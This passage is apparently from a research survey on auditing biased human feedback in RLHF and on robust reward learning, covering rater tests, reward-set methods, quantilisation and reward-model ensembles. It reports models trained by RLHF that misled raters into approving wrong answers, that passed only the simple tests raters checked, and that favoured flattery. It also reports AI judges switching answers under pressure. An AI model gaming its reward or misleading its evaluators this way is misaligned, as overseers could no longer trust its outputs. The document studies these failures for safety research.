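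Discarding inconsistent raters to reduce noise may therefore also make the labels stricter. The result does not show whether stricter labels are better. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a rater who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones may look inconsistent on this measure. Ghafouri and colleagues do not determine whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

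To check whether raters are consistent, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, repeating 5 per cent adds only $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. But a rater who always rewards flattery passes this test perfectly, as does one who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "practical". To find differences in interpretation, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters and checking whether particular questions work differently for different groups.

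When raters explain their choices, a plausible explanation is poor evidence that the recorded label is the one they intended. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses and then explain some of their choices in writing. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. They objected in only 18 of these 200 cases. In 42 cases, they gave reasons that fitted the rejected response, and in 69, they gave reasons that fitted their original choice without mentioning the swap. The swap came after the choice, so the experiment does not show that the original choices were wrong.

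AI judges have a different weakness. Wu tested fifteen language models, and nine of them almost always noticed the mistake when told calmly that they had chosen the response they had rejected. But when the experimenter called the rejected response much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice about 91 per cent of the time. An auditor who repeats a question to an AI judge therefore has to avoid hinting at an answer.

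### Comparing raters who work under different conditions

Comparing groups of raters may reveal an error that is consistent within one group. If an auditor randomly assigns raters to two conditions and gives them the same responses, any difference in their preferences must come from the conditions or from chance. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) used this approach in a human study to test whether raters' beliefs about an AI agent affect how they judge its behaviour. Priming raters with different beliefs about the agent's abilities produced a statistically significant change in their preferences.

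A difference between two groups' labels for the same behaviour means that the labels depend on something besides that behaviour, but it does not identify which group is closer to the intended objective. If both groups share a bias, comparing them will not reveal it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for sustained strain, which could affect many raters at once. Workers who label data for AI companies may spend long periods reading about abuse, self-harm or violence, often for low pay and with little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that the strain may lead raters to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If a fraction f of labels comes from strained raters, and strain changes their probability of choosing a response by δ, the overall share of labels choosing that response changes by f × δ.

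In one illustration, strain affects 20 per cent of labels and raises the probability of preferring one response by 15 percentage points in those labels, so an even split overall becomes 53 to 47. This adds 0.12 to the learned reward gap. With strong optimisation (β = 5), two responses that would otherwise be equally likely have probabilities of about 65 and 35 per cent.

Adding raters under the same conditions would not remove this shift. Shared conditions can also make an audit look more precise than it is. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

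The proposal includes no data from raters, and its evidence that data workers are under strain comes mainly from content moderation. The planned pilot would use 200 prompts and three successive versions of one language model to measure features of the responses, including how soon they validate the user's feelings and how often they do so compared with suggesting help. Much of that model's preference data came from GPT-4o, so the pilot would not directly test strained human raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that even a positive result would not establish that strain was the cause. To test that, an auditor would need a controlled experiment, or rater identities and timestamps to see whether preferences drift as raters see more distressing material.

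### Checking raters against known answers

The other tests look for choices that change when they should not, so they can miss an error that every rater makes consistently. An auditor can detect such an error by using tasks whose right answers are already known. This test works best for factual questions and programs, because the right answer is harder to define for questions of tone or values.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions on surgery, two areas of law, and the constructed language Lojban. Participants estimated the probability of each of two possible answers, read an answer from GPT-4, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and then gave a final estimate. The instructions warned them that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75 per cent of the questions.

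Participants ended up right on 74 per cent of questions, or 73 per cent if they had also received research suggestions from GPT-4, which was no better than if they had accepted all its answers. Their research increased their confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers, although by less than in its right ones. Many took the absence of a clear contradiction as confirmation. The participants were not experts, and the study used an older model and only simple forms of help. Specialists or better methods might do more to correct the error, but giving raters more time will not always be enough.

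The study also illustrates how average accuracy can mislead. A rater who accepts every answer from a model that is right 75 per cent of the time will be 75 per cent accurate but catch none of its mistakes. An auditor therefore has to include enough wrong answers and report how often raters approve them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this rate before and after training. In one task, a language model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Raters could read the story and had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to test each one. Separate reference answers and tests established which outputs were correct.

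RLHF raised human approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points while barely changing how often the models were right. Raters also made more mistakes:

| Task and training reward | Wrong human judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
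| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

For the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because the student raters usually tried only two or three simple tests. Human judgements correlated more closely with passing those two tests (0.59) than with whether the program was correct (0.49).

### The dispute over whether the training was realistic

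Wen and colleagues presented these results as the unintended effect of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disagreed. During training on the story questions, the software cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88 per cent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the stories. As a result, the language model usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not check it, so the main way left to get more reward was to argue persuasively.

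Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original training result with the general reward model. They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had barely changed in the original. When they removed the full stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the stories therefore explained most of the improvement, but the older model or the prompts must have contributed to the original failure.

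Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software commonly cuts long texts and that many companies cannot afford to do otherwise. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long source. They maintained that the deception was unintended, but accepted that people might disagree about what counts as unintended. Chandna and colleagues objected that the paper had not mentioned these restrictions, and that earlier experiments with similar restrictions had given judges other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

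The reanalysis seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF misleads people on questions like these, because correct answers earned more reward once the model could read the story. But it covered only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. The programming set-up had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the task descriptions cut short, but the critics thought this was unlikely to explain most of the effect there.

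The measurements of the raters are also less open to challenge than the claim about training. The raters had the full stories, yet they approved more than 40 per cent of the wrong answers in the comparison even before RLHF. This gives an auditor direct evidence that people working under time pressure lean towards approving wrong answers that come with an argument. How much training worsens this probably depends on whether the model can get a higher reward by answering correctly.

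### Why filters for random noise miss errors tied to features

Many automatic methods for cleaning unreliable labels train a reward model, then remove or give less weight to labels to which the model assigns a low probability. This works well for random errors in clear comparisons. If the model scores one response 3 points higher than the other, a correct label adds 0.05 to the loss and a flipped one adds 3.05, so flipped labels are easy to detect.

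A bias tied to a recognisable feature has the opposite effect, because the reward model learns to predict it. In the flattery example, a vote for the flattering reply adds a penalty of 0.42 and a vote for the accurate reply adds 1.07, so a filter that removes the most surprising labels removes votes for the accurate reply first. Removing a quarter of those votes raises the flattering reply's share from 66 to 72 per cent.

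*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested a leading denoising method on simulated robots. A program that knew the true reward supplied the labels, and Li and colleagues flipped 10 to 40 per cent of them under each of two kinds of noise. Uniform noise gives every label the same chance of being wrong, while under feature-dependent noise the chance varies with what the rater is comparing, for example because two movements look alike or one uses much larger forces.

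Some feature-dependent error patterns greatly reduced the performance of the denoising method, and methods with no denoising did better in most settings. One exception was a walking task, where errors linked to the size of the forces were easier to detect than uniform ones. Many of the simulated errors did not consistently favour one kind of behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about biases such as a preference for flattery.

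In Wu's corruption experiment, swapping the labels on the 30 per cent of comparisons with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the same number with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Errors in close comparisons are the hardest to filter out, because neither answer is very surprising, and they are probably also the most common.

Automatic cleaning can therefore make a biased dataset look better while making the intended objective harder to recover. When a filter removes the labels that contradict the bias, the remaining labels fit the biased objective more closely, and a developer who relies on the agreement assumption has even more reason to exclude the intended objective.

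## Building the set of plausible objectives and choosing a policy for all of them

Even unbiased labels usually fit many objectives. In robust optimisation, the developer turns each piece of feedback into a constraint, keeps every reward function that meets all the constraints, and looks for a policy that is acceptable under every function in this set. These functions often favour different policies, so the result depends on both the set and the developer's rule for choosing between policies.

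### From feedback to constraints

Lazzati and Metelli treat each piece of feedback as limiting the intended objective to a set of reward functions. If a rater prefers one response to another, the set contains every function that scores the preferred response at least as high. If a person demonstrates the task instead, the developer assumes that the demonstrator falls short of the best possible result by at most t, and keeps every function for which this is true. A larger t suits a less skilled demonstrator and keeps more functions. The plausible set is the intersection of all these sets, so new feedback can shrink it but never enlarge it.

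For example, let the reward again be a weighted sum of accuracy and length, with weights a and l, either of which may now be negative. Each pair of weights is a point on a disc centred on zero, and the share of the disc that meets every constraint measures how ambiguous the feedback is. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses this measure. Three comparisons, added one after another, shrink the set as follows:

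| Comparison added | Constraint | Share of the disc left |
|---|---|---|
| Long and accurate beats short and inaccurate | a + l ≥ 0 | 50% |
| Short and accurate beats long and inaccurate | a ≥ l | 25% |
| Long and accurate beats short and accurate | l ≥ 0 | 12.5% |

Repeating the comparison in the top row a thousand times would still leave half the disc. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* likewise found in simulations that ambiguity depended on how the compared behaviours differed, not on the amount of feedback.

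One wrong label can exclude the intended objective. If readers care only about accuracy, the intended weights are a = 1 and l = 0. Raters impressed by length might prefer the long, inaccurate answer to the short, accurate one, which gives the constraint l ≥ a. The intended weights violate this constraint, and no later feedback can restore them.

Developers can allow for random error by using how often raters chose each response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if raters choose one response over another 88 per cent of the time, the reward gap between the two is about 2. If that share comes from 100 labels, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 80 to 93 per cent, so the developer would keep every reward function with a gap between 1.4 and 2.6. This range narrows with more labels, whether or not the raters are biased.

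Some functions meet every constraint but are useless as objectives. A function that gives every choice the same score satisfies any requirement that one choice score at least as high as another, and it makes any demonstrator look optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) warns that a solver may return such a function. It suggests adding constraints, such as known performance gaps between demonstrators, or selecting a function that clearly separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be much worse.

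### Treating a written reward as evidence

A hand-written reward function can also serve as evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The engineer considers only grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. If the robot takes the reward function literally, it may drive into the lava, because the function's score for lava is arbitrary.

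Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the engineer chose a function that works well in the environment the engineer was thinking of:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × true score of the behaviour it produces in training)

Here β measures how good the engineer is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule turns this formula into a probability for each possible true reward. The training environment had no lava, so a function that penalises lava heavily would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it, and both remain plausible. The robot draws a sample of plausible functions and plans a route that does as well as possible under the worst of them.

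In simulations, the training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Robots that used this method entered the lava much less often than literal robots. They avoided it reliably when they could observe the terrain type directly, and nearly as well when they had only 50 raw sensor readings. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the three familiar types. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robots. The cautious robots found it harder to infer the plausible functions from the classifier's output.

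Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot this cautious would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also needs a prior that includes a good approximation to the true reward. Its model of the engineer's mistakes does not cover systematic ones, so an engineer who consistently undervalued safety, even in the training environment, would mislead it.

### How much the set can guarantee

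By the worst-case bound, a policy's true loss is at most its worst loss over a set that contains the intended objective, so a developer can pick the policy whose worst loss is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli call the loss that remains the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task:

uninformativeness = min over policies π of [ max over r in R of L(r, π) ]

The same feedback may be informative for one task and not for another. In the earlier example, the three weightings of accuracy and length all gave the long, accurate answer the top score of 2. A system that can write such an answer loses nothing under any of them, so the uninformativeness is zero. A system that knows too little to write one may have to choose between a short, accurate answer and a long, inaccurate one. Each of these scores 2 under one weighting and 0 under another, so either choice could lose 2 points.

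Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the calculation with a simulated road on which a driver passes balls, squares and triangles. Alice values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, but the learner is not given these values. It must estimate how much more Alice would like a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The learner receives one demonstration and five comparisons, all consistent with Alice's values.

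Across the plausible set, the answer ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, and the uninformativeness is half the width of the range, 0.82. The actual error is only 0.19, but the learner can't calculate it from the feedback. A method that picked an arbitrary function from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't determine which policy Alice prefers. A developer who needs that answer must collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

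The bound can hold even if R doesn't contain the intended objective. A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* observed that it is enough for every plan ruled out by the true preferences to be ruled out by some objective in the set. For the bound, this means that every policy under consideration must have a loss under some member of R at least as large as its true loss. This weaker condition makes small errors in the set tolerable. It doesn't help with a bias that all the plausible objectives share. If they all favour flattery, for example, none of them will rule out a flattering reply.

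### Three rules for choosing a policy

The bound holds for any definition of loss, so the developer still has to decide what counts as a bad result. Suppose the plausible set contains two objectives and the system has three options:

| Option | Score under objective 1 | Score under objective 2 | Equal-weight average | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 | 5 |
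| B | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 9 |

Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score available under the same objective. Option C, for example, has a regret of 13 − 4 = 9 under objective 1 and none under objective 2. A developer who maximises the average score picks A. Under maximin, the developer picks the option with the highest worst score, which is C. Under minimax regret, the developer picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is B.

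If the weights are right, no other rule does better in expectation than the average, but it picks A, which scores zero under objective 2. Maximin guarantees at least 4 points whichever objective is right, which may matter most when a low score means disaster. But its choice scores 5 points less than B under objective 1, and its worst score is only 1 point higher than B's. Minimax regret limits how much the developer can lose by not knowing the objective, and it ignores losses that no policy could have avoided.

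Maximin also depends on where each objective's zero is set, which comparisons cannot determine because subtracting a constant from all of an objective's scores changes no preference. If the developer subtracts A's score under each objective, A scores 0 under both, while B falls to −4 and C to −9 under objective 1, so maximin picks A. Subtracting B's scores instead makes it pick B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and concluded that a worst-case rule needs a common reference point. They tried several, and the best in their tests was the typical behaviour from the training environment.

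Neither the average nor minimax regret has this problem, but both depend on the scale of each objective. Doubling all the scores under objective 2 gives B the best average, and halving them makes A the minimax regret choice. Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the minimax regret choice. If the developer adds option D, which scores 0 under objective 1 and 13 under objective 2, the largest regret rises to 10 for B and stays at 9 for C. The minimax regret choice then switches from B to C, although D has a largest regret of 13.

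The problem of scale is severe when the feedback consists of demonstrations. A demonstrator who is optimal under some reward function is still optimal when every score is multiplied by ten, which also multiplies every regret by ten. Without a limit on the scores, the worst-case regret is therefore infinite for every policy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, restrict each score to between −1 and 1 when they describe the worst-case rule. They acknowledge that the bias introduced by this limit is unknown, and that the rule can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute.

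That paper prefers an average but shows that its weights need care as well. Even giving every function within the limits the same weight treats some demonstrated policies as much more probable than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. The paper uses weights that remove this imbalance. The average is then easier to work with, because a policy's average score over many functions equals its score under the average function. The developer can compute that one function and optimise it in the usual way.

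### Between the average and the worst case

A developer can also mix the rules. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) argues that the right amount of caution depends on the task. A self-driving car should treat an unknown object as a hazard, while a robot vacuum does not need to avoid an unfamiliar carpet. But a car that never merges onto a busy motorway is too cautious.

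Their method, known as BROIL, starts from a probability distribution over reward functions, which may come from demonstrations or from inverse reward design. It then maximises:

λ × average score + (1 − λ) × average score in the worst cases

One way to score a policy is to average its performance over the worst part of the distribution of plausible objectives, such as the worst 5 per cent. Financial analysts call this average the conditional value at risk. Unlike the minimum, it does not depend entirely on the one objective under which the policy scores lowest.

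The number λ sets the balance. With equal weights, and the worst cases defined as the worst half of the distribution, the best option in the table under the blend is C when λ is below 0.4, B when it is between 0.4 and about 0.86, and A above that.

Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on two small problems. In one, a factory has to decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Leaving a machine alone is cheap on average, but the risk of a very high cost grows as it ages. With 2,000 sampled cost functions, the policy with the best average performance never replaced any parts. The most cautious policy sometimes replaced parts in middle-aged machines and always replaced them in the oldest. Policies in between performed slightly worse on average but much better in the worst 1 per cent of cases.

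The other problem was a grid of white and red squares. The only demonstration stayed on white, so it did not show how bad red was. The most cautious policy depended on which of two reasonable definitions of a bad result BROIL used. When BROIL scored routes directly, the policy took a short cut through a red square, because some of the sampled functions penalised white squares too and so favoured short routes. When BROIL scored routes relative to the demonstrator's, the policy avoided red completely.

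Brown and colleagues warn that BROIL does not guarantee safety, because it protects only against the uncertainty in the distribution over reward functions it is given. The calculation remains practical for problems with thousands of states. Developers of large language models cannot list the plausible reward functions, so they usually train several reward models as a rough substitute.

### Limiting how hard the system optimises

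Quantilisation doesn't require a list of objectives. The developer starts with a trusted source of actions, such as records of what people do or a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning. The system ranks these actions by their estimated score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of always taking the best.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the appeal with a large heap of apples, only one of which is rotten. A random pick is very probably safe, but a search for the most extreme apple may find the rotten one. Picking at random from the top-scoring share q of plans makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was originally. If one in 1,000 of the original plans is disastrous and q is 10 per cent, the chance of a disaster is at most 1 in 100, even if every disastrous plan has a top score. A system that always chose the highest-scoring plan might choose a disastrous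 one every time.

*Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* describes this as protection against an adversary that can mislead the system about its objective, but only by a limited total amount. The adversary might use the whole amount to make one terrible plan look excellent, or to make many good plans look slightly worse. If it can overrate the original actions by at most 0.01 points on average, and cannot underrate any, the chosen action is overrated by at most 0.01/q points on average, which is 0.1 points when q is 10 per cent.

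Quantilisation protects well against rare errors and poorly against common ones. Suppose the starting model gives flattering replies 20 per cent of the time and the biased reward model scores them above the others. With q at 50 per cent, quantilisation doubles the share of flattering replies to 40 per cent, and with q at 20 per cent it makes every reply flattering.

The developer also has to set q without clear guidance. In the 2017 post, Demski compares it to a knob and asks why anyone would stop turning it up while results kept improving. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies a quantilising agent, takes the threshold as given and leaves open whether an agent could adjust it itself. Demski adds that nothing stops a quantilising system from building a second system that maximises without restraint. A commenter raised the problem of long sequences of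 decisions. If a system picks from the top 10 per cent at each of three steps, a disastrous sequence can become 1,000 times as likely as it was originally. *Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted source of actions would come from.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting optimisation in this way would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it weakens all of an agent's planning, good and bad. The paper lists training with robust optimisation criteria as a separate option.

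### The dispute over averaging

In 2019, Demski and Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, disagreed about whether maximising an average over objectives protects enough against Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimises for it. Armstrong's *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019) considers a system that, when told to avoid some outcome, narrowly avoids it and does nearly the same thing instead. Armstrong argued that the system could instead treat the instruction as evidence about what people want to avoid, as long as it correctly modelled people's narrowness and overconfidence. *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* claims more generally that maximising an average works well if the average accounts for all the available uncertainty and knowledge.

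Demski replies that an average of reward functions is itself a reward function, and asks why a mixture of nearly correct functions would be safe to optimise if a single nearly correct one is dangerous. The mixture may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimisation, but it could still fail in the same way.

A short calculation shows where Demski's threshold of half the weight comes from. Score every objective from 0 to 1, and let the true objective have weight w. A plan that is perfect under the true objective has an average of at least w. A plan that scores u under it has an average of at most wu + (1 − w). The plan with the highest average must therefore satisfy:

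u ≥ (2w − 1) / w

If the true objective has a weight of 0.6, the chosen policy is guaranteed to achieve at least a third of the best possible score on it. The guaranteed minimum falls to zero at a weight of 0.5, and below that there is no guarantee. Demski presents this as a rough first analysis and adds that the score on the true objective will usually be higher, because the other candidates fit the same evidence and so tend to agree with it.

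Armstrong's objection concerned steep losses when something vital runs short. Suppose the true objective has a weight of only 0.1, and a plan raises the score of every other objective from 0.5 to 1 by using up something vital. This adds 0.45 to the average. If the plan also lowers the true objective by 10 points, it subtracts 1 from the average, so a system that maximises the average rejects it. An objective with a small weight can therefore be well protected, but only if the developer knows that such losses are possible and scales the scores accordingly. Demski instead suggested making assumptions about how much the candidate objectives agree.

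Another commenter thought that disagreement between the candidates would solve the problem, because a system could ask people for clarification whenever a plan scored very badly under one of the plausible objectives. Demski agreed that this would help at first, but eventually the system would have learned everything it could with reasonable effort, and would then optimise the remaining mixture of objectives. Familiar plans tend to score fairly well under all the candidates, while the scores of unfamiliar plans vary much more. A hard search for the highest average score is therefore likely to pick an unfamiliar plan, which may score well under most of the candidates but badly under the true one.

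Demski mentioned a rule that would prevent this by multiplying the objectives' scores instead of adding them, with the weights as exponents. A zero under any objective then makes the product zero. In the table of options, the product is 0 for A, about 5.2 for B and about 4.5 for C, so the rule picks B. However, the rule needs a meaningful zero for every objective, and Demski expected it to have other problems too.

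Armstrong also argued against worst-case rules. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 things is vital and nobody knows which. Losing one at random reduces the expected value by about 0.1 per cent. A rule based only on the minimum treats each one as certainly vital, and would sacrifice nearly everything else to keep them all. Armstrong argued that anyone who recommends such a rule must have a reason to think the average would go wrong. That person could account for that reason in the average, as a larger weight or a steeper penalty, and then weigh it against other goals.

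This argument is convincing when the developer can express the reason as a number. It is weaker when the developer is confident that the true objective lies within certain limits but has no basis for assigning probabilities to the candidates. Lazzati and Metelli give this as their reason for using the worst case. Their later finding about equal weights shows that an average chosen without such a basis can include hidden assumptions. A worst-case rule also has hidden assumptions, in the limits and scales that define the set.

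Recent theory gives some support to worst-case rules. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a learner whose hypotheses describe the world only partly, so that an adversary may choose the rest. They note that choosing by the worst case over a set of probability distributions follows from natural axioms about preferences. They also give an efficient learning method for one class of problems and prove that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so efficient methods for those probably do not exist. In their setting, though, the learner knows the reward function and is uncertain about the world. The candidates must also include the true hypothesis, although it can be a partial description.

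Demski preferred calibrated learning, in which a system corrects its estimates when they turn out to be too high. If plans with an estimated value above 0.99 prove to be worth 0.5 on average, the system learns to lower its estimates for such plans. This works only if the system eventually sees the true value. A system that checked its estimates against biased ratings would find the estimates accurate and keep the bias. Biased feedback also limits averages and worst-case rules, because neither protects an objective that the feedback has already excluded.

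### When the reward is right but the revealing situations are rare

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies a worst-case rule to a related problem, goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In the paper's main example, a mouse learns to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, so a mouse that runs to that corner does almost as well as one that looks for cheese. The difference appears after training, when the cheese is somewhere else.

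Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare two ways of training the mouse. The standard way maximises the average score over a fixed mix of mazes. The other adds an adversary, a program that keeps selecting the mazes where the mouse's regret is highest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary selects more and more mazes with the cheese away from the corner, until the mouse learns to look for it.

The paper proves a theorem about each method. Let α be the share of training mazes that distinguish the two goals, and suppose that training gets within ε of the best possible average score, on a scale from 0 to 1. If α is no larger than ε, standard training may produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly. For example, if 1 per cent of the mazes distinguish the goals, ignoring the cheese lowers the average training score by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best average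 may never correct it. Under minimax regret, any policy within ε of the best solution also scores within ε of the best possible in deployment, whatever the mix of mazes there. This second theorem assumes that the policy can see the whole maze, but a slightly weaker version covers partly visible mazes.

The experiments used three simulated tasks and varied the share of revealing mazes from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison. Mice given standard training ran to the corner unless at least about 10 per cent of the training mazes were revealing. All the regret-based methods solved the same task at 1 per cent, and some at lower shares. When the training mazes usually had the cheese on a dish, standard training needed the cheese and dish to be apart in only about 1 per cent of mazes.

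Some regret-based methods still failed when revealing mazes were extremely rare, because the simpler adversaries seldom came across one to select. An adversary that could edit mazes did better. It could prevent the failure even when the original mix had no revealing mazes, provided its edits could move the cheese away from the corner.

Estimating regret was also difficult. It requires the best possible score in each maze, and the practical methods used the highest score the mouse had reached so far. This worked badly in the third task, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training mazes usually had few keys and many chests, while the revealing ones had many keys and few chests. The mouse seldom reached a high score in the revealing mazes by chance, so the adversary underestimated regret there. The more flexible adversary then did worse than standard training. When the researchers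 gave that adversary the exact best score for each maze, it succeeded in all three tasks at every share above zero that they tested.

An appendix shows that maximin can fail where minimax regret succeeds. If some mazes have no route to the cheese, every policy scores zero in them. Selecting mazes only by lowest score then concentrates training on those mazes, and the policy learns nothing about the goal. Regret is zero in them, so an adversary that selects mazes for high regret avoids them.

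These results do not carry over directly to biased human feedback. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the mazes that distinguish the two goals, so the mouse is rewarded for reaching the cheese and never for reaching an empty corner. The adversary therefore only has to find those mazes. Biased feedback is wrong in the situations that would distinguish the goals, however common those situations are.

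An adversary that measured regret by the raters' scores could make flattery worse. Regret would be highest on prompts where the policy still corrected the user, because the raters would have preferred it to agree. The adversary would select those prompts, and the policy would learn to flatter there too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a reward may well be wrong in such rare cases, and suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain there and reward behaviour that is safe despite the uncertainty.

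## Training language models against the worst plausible reward

Nobody can list every plausible reward function for a language model, so researchers use approximations. They train several reward models and take the lowest score, train one reward model to be as pessimistic as the feedback allows, or assume an adversary can change the learned rewards by up to a fixed amount. Each approach has reduced over-optimisation in some experiments. It is harder to tell whether any of them protects against biased raters, because in many of the experiments the same model produced the training labels and judged the results.

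### Taking the lowest score from several reward models

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. If a developer trains five reward models on the same comparisons but starts each from different random values, all five will predict those comparisons about equally well. They may still score unfamiliar responses differently, so each is roughly a sample from the plausible set.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much such models disagree. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds and trained five reward models from each copy. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons of summaries. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

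Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores. Suppose three reward models give a response 2, 2 and −1. The average is 1 and the minimum is −1. The third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. The variance here is 2, so a multiplier of 0.5 gives a combined score of 0. One model that badly overrates the response can make the average too high, but the minimum is too high only if every model overrates it.

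*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) places these rules in a single framework, in which an adversary can shift weight towards the more pessimistic scores but pays a cost for doing so. The standard formula for this kind of problem is:

combined score = −(1/η) × log(average of e^(−η × score))

The result is close to the average when η is near 0 and close to the minimum when η is very large. For small η, it is roughly the average minus η/2 times the variance.

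Taking the minimum for each response is more cautious than maximin, which selects the policy with the highest worst-case average. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 2 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 2. A policy that gives each response half the time averages 1 under both models, but the minimum for each response is 0. Like maximin, the minimum also depends on where each model's zero is set. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that keeps each model's scores centred near zero.

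To test the rules, Coste and colleagues used a set-up from an earlier study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A "gold" reward model stands in for people and labels pairs of responses. Smaller reward models learn from those labels, a policy trains against the smaller models, and the gold model then scores the policy's responses. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of the ensembles consisted of five models with 44 million each. In some runs, Coste and colleagues flipped 25 per cent of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between human raters.

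They first used best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest reward. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation in either case, but the average over-optimised when the labels were noisy.

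Coste and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when they added a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed this second penalty to be 20 times as large to eliminate over-optimisation, which made the final policy noticeably worse.

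Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. Their reward models for summaries and chatbot replies learned from human comparisons rather than from a gold model. Ensembles still helped, especially when each member was pretrained separately. With the largest reward models, best-of-n summaries beat the starting model's 90 per cent of the time when chosen by a separately pretrained ensemble, 87.3 per cent when the ensemble's members shared pretraining, and 85.3 per cent when chosen by a single reward model. Averaging the members' scores usually worked as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the minimum was generally worse. Reinforcement learning still over-optimised some of the ensembles.

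### Errors that every reward model shares

Taking the minimum cannot remove an error that appears in every score. If raters overvalue flattery by 1.5 points and all three models learn this, the scores of 2, 2 and −1 become 3.5, 3.5 and 0.5. The average, the minimum and the variance-penalised score all rise by 1.5. The variance does not change, so the models' disagreement does not reveal the error.

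Eisenstein and colleagues observed shared errors in practice. About 8 per cent of the chatbot replies in the human data used a particular list format, which was equally common among preferred and rejected replies. After training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's replies used it. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When the policy was trained for factual consistency, its summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers. In each case, all the reward models favoured the change.

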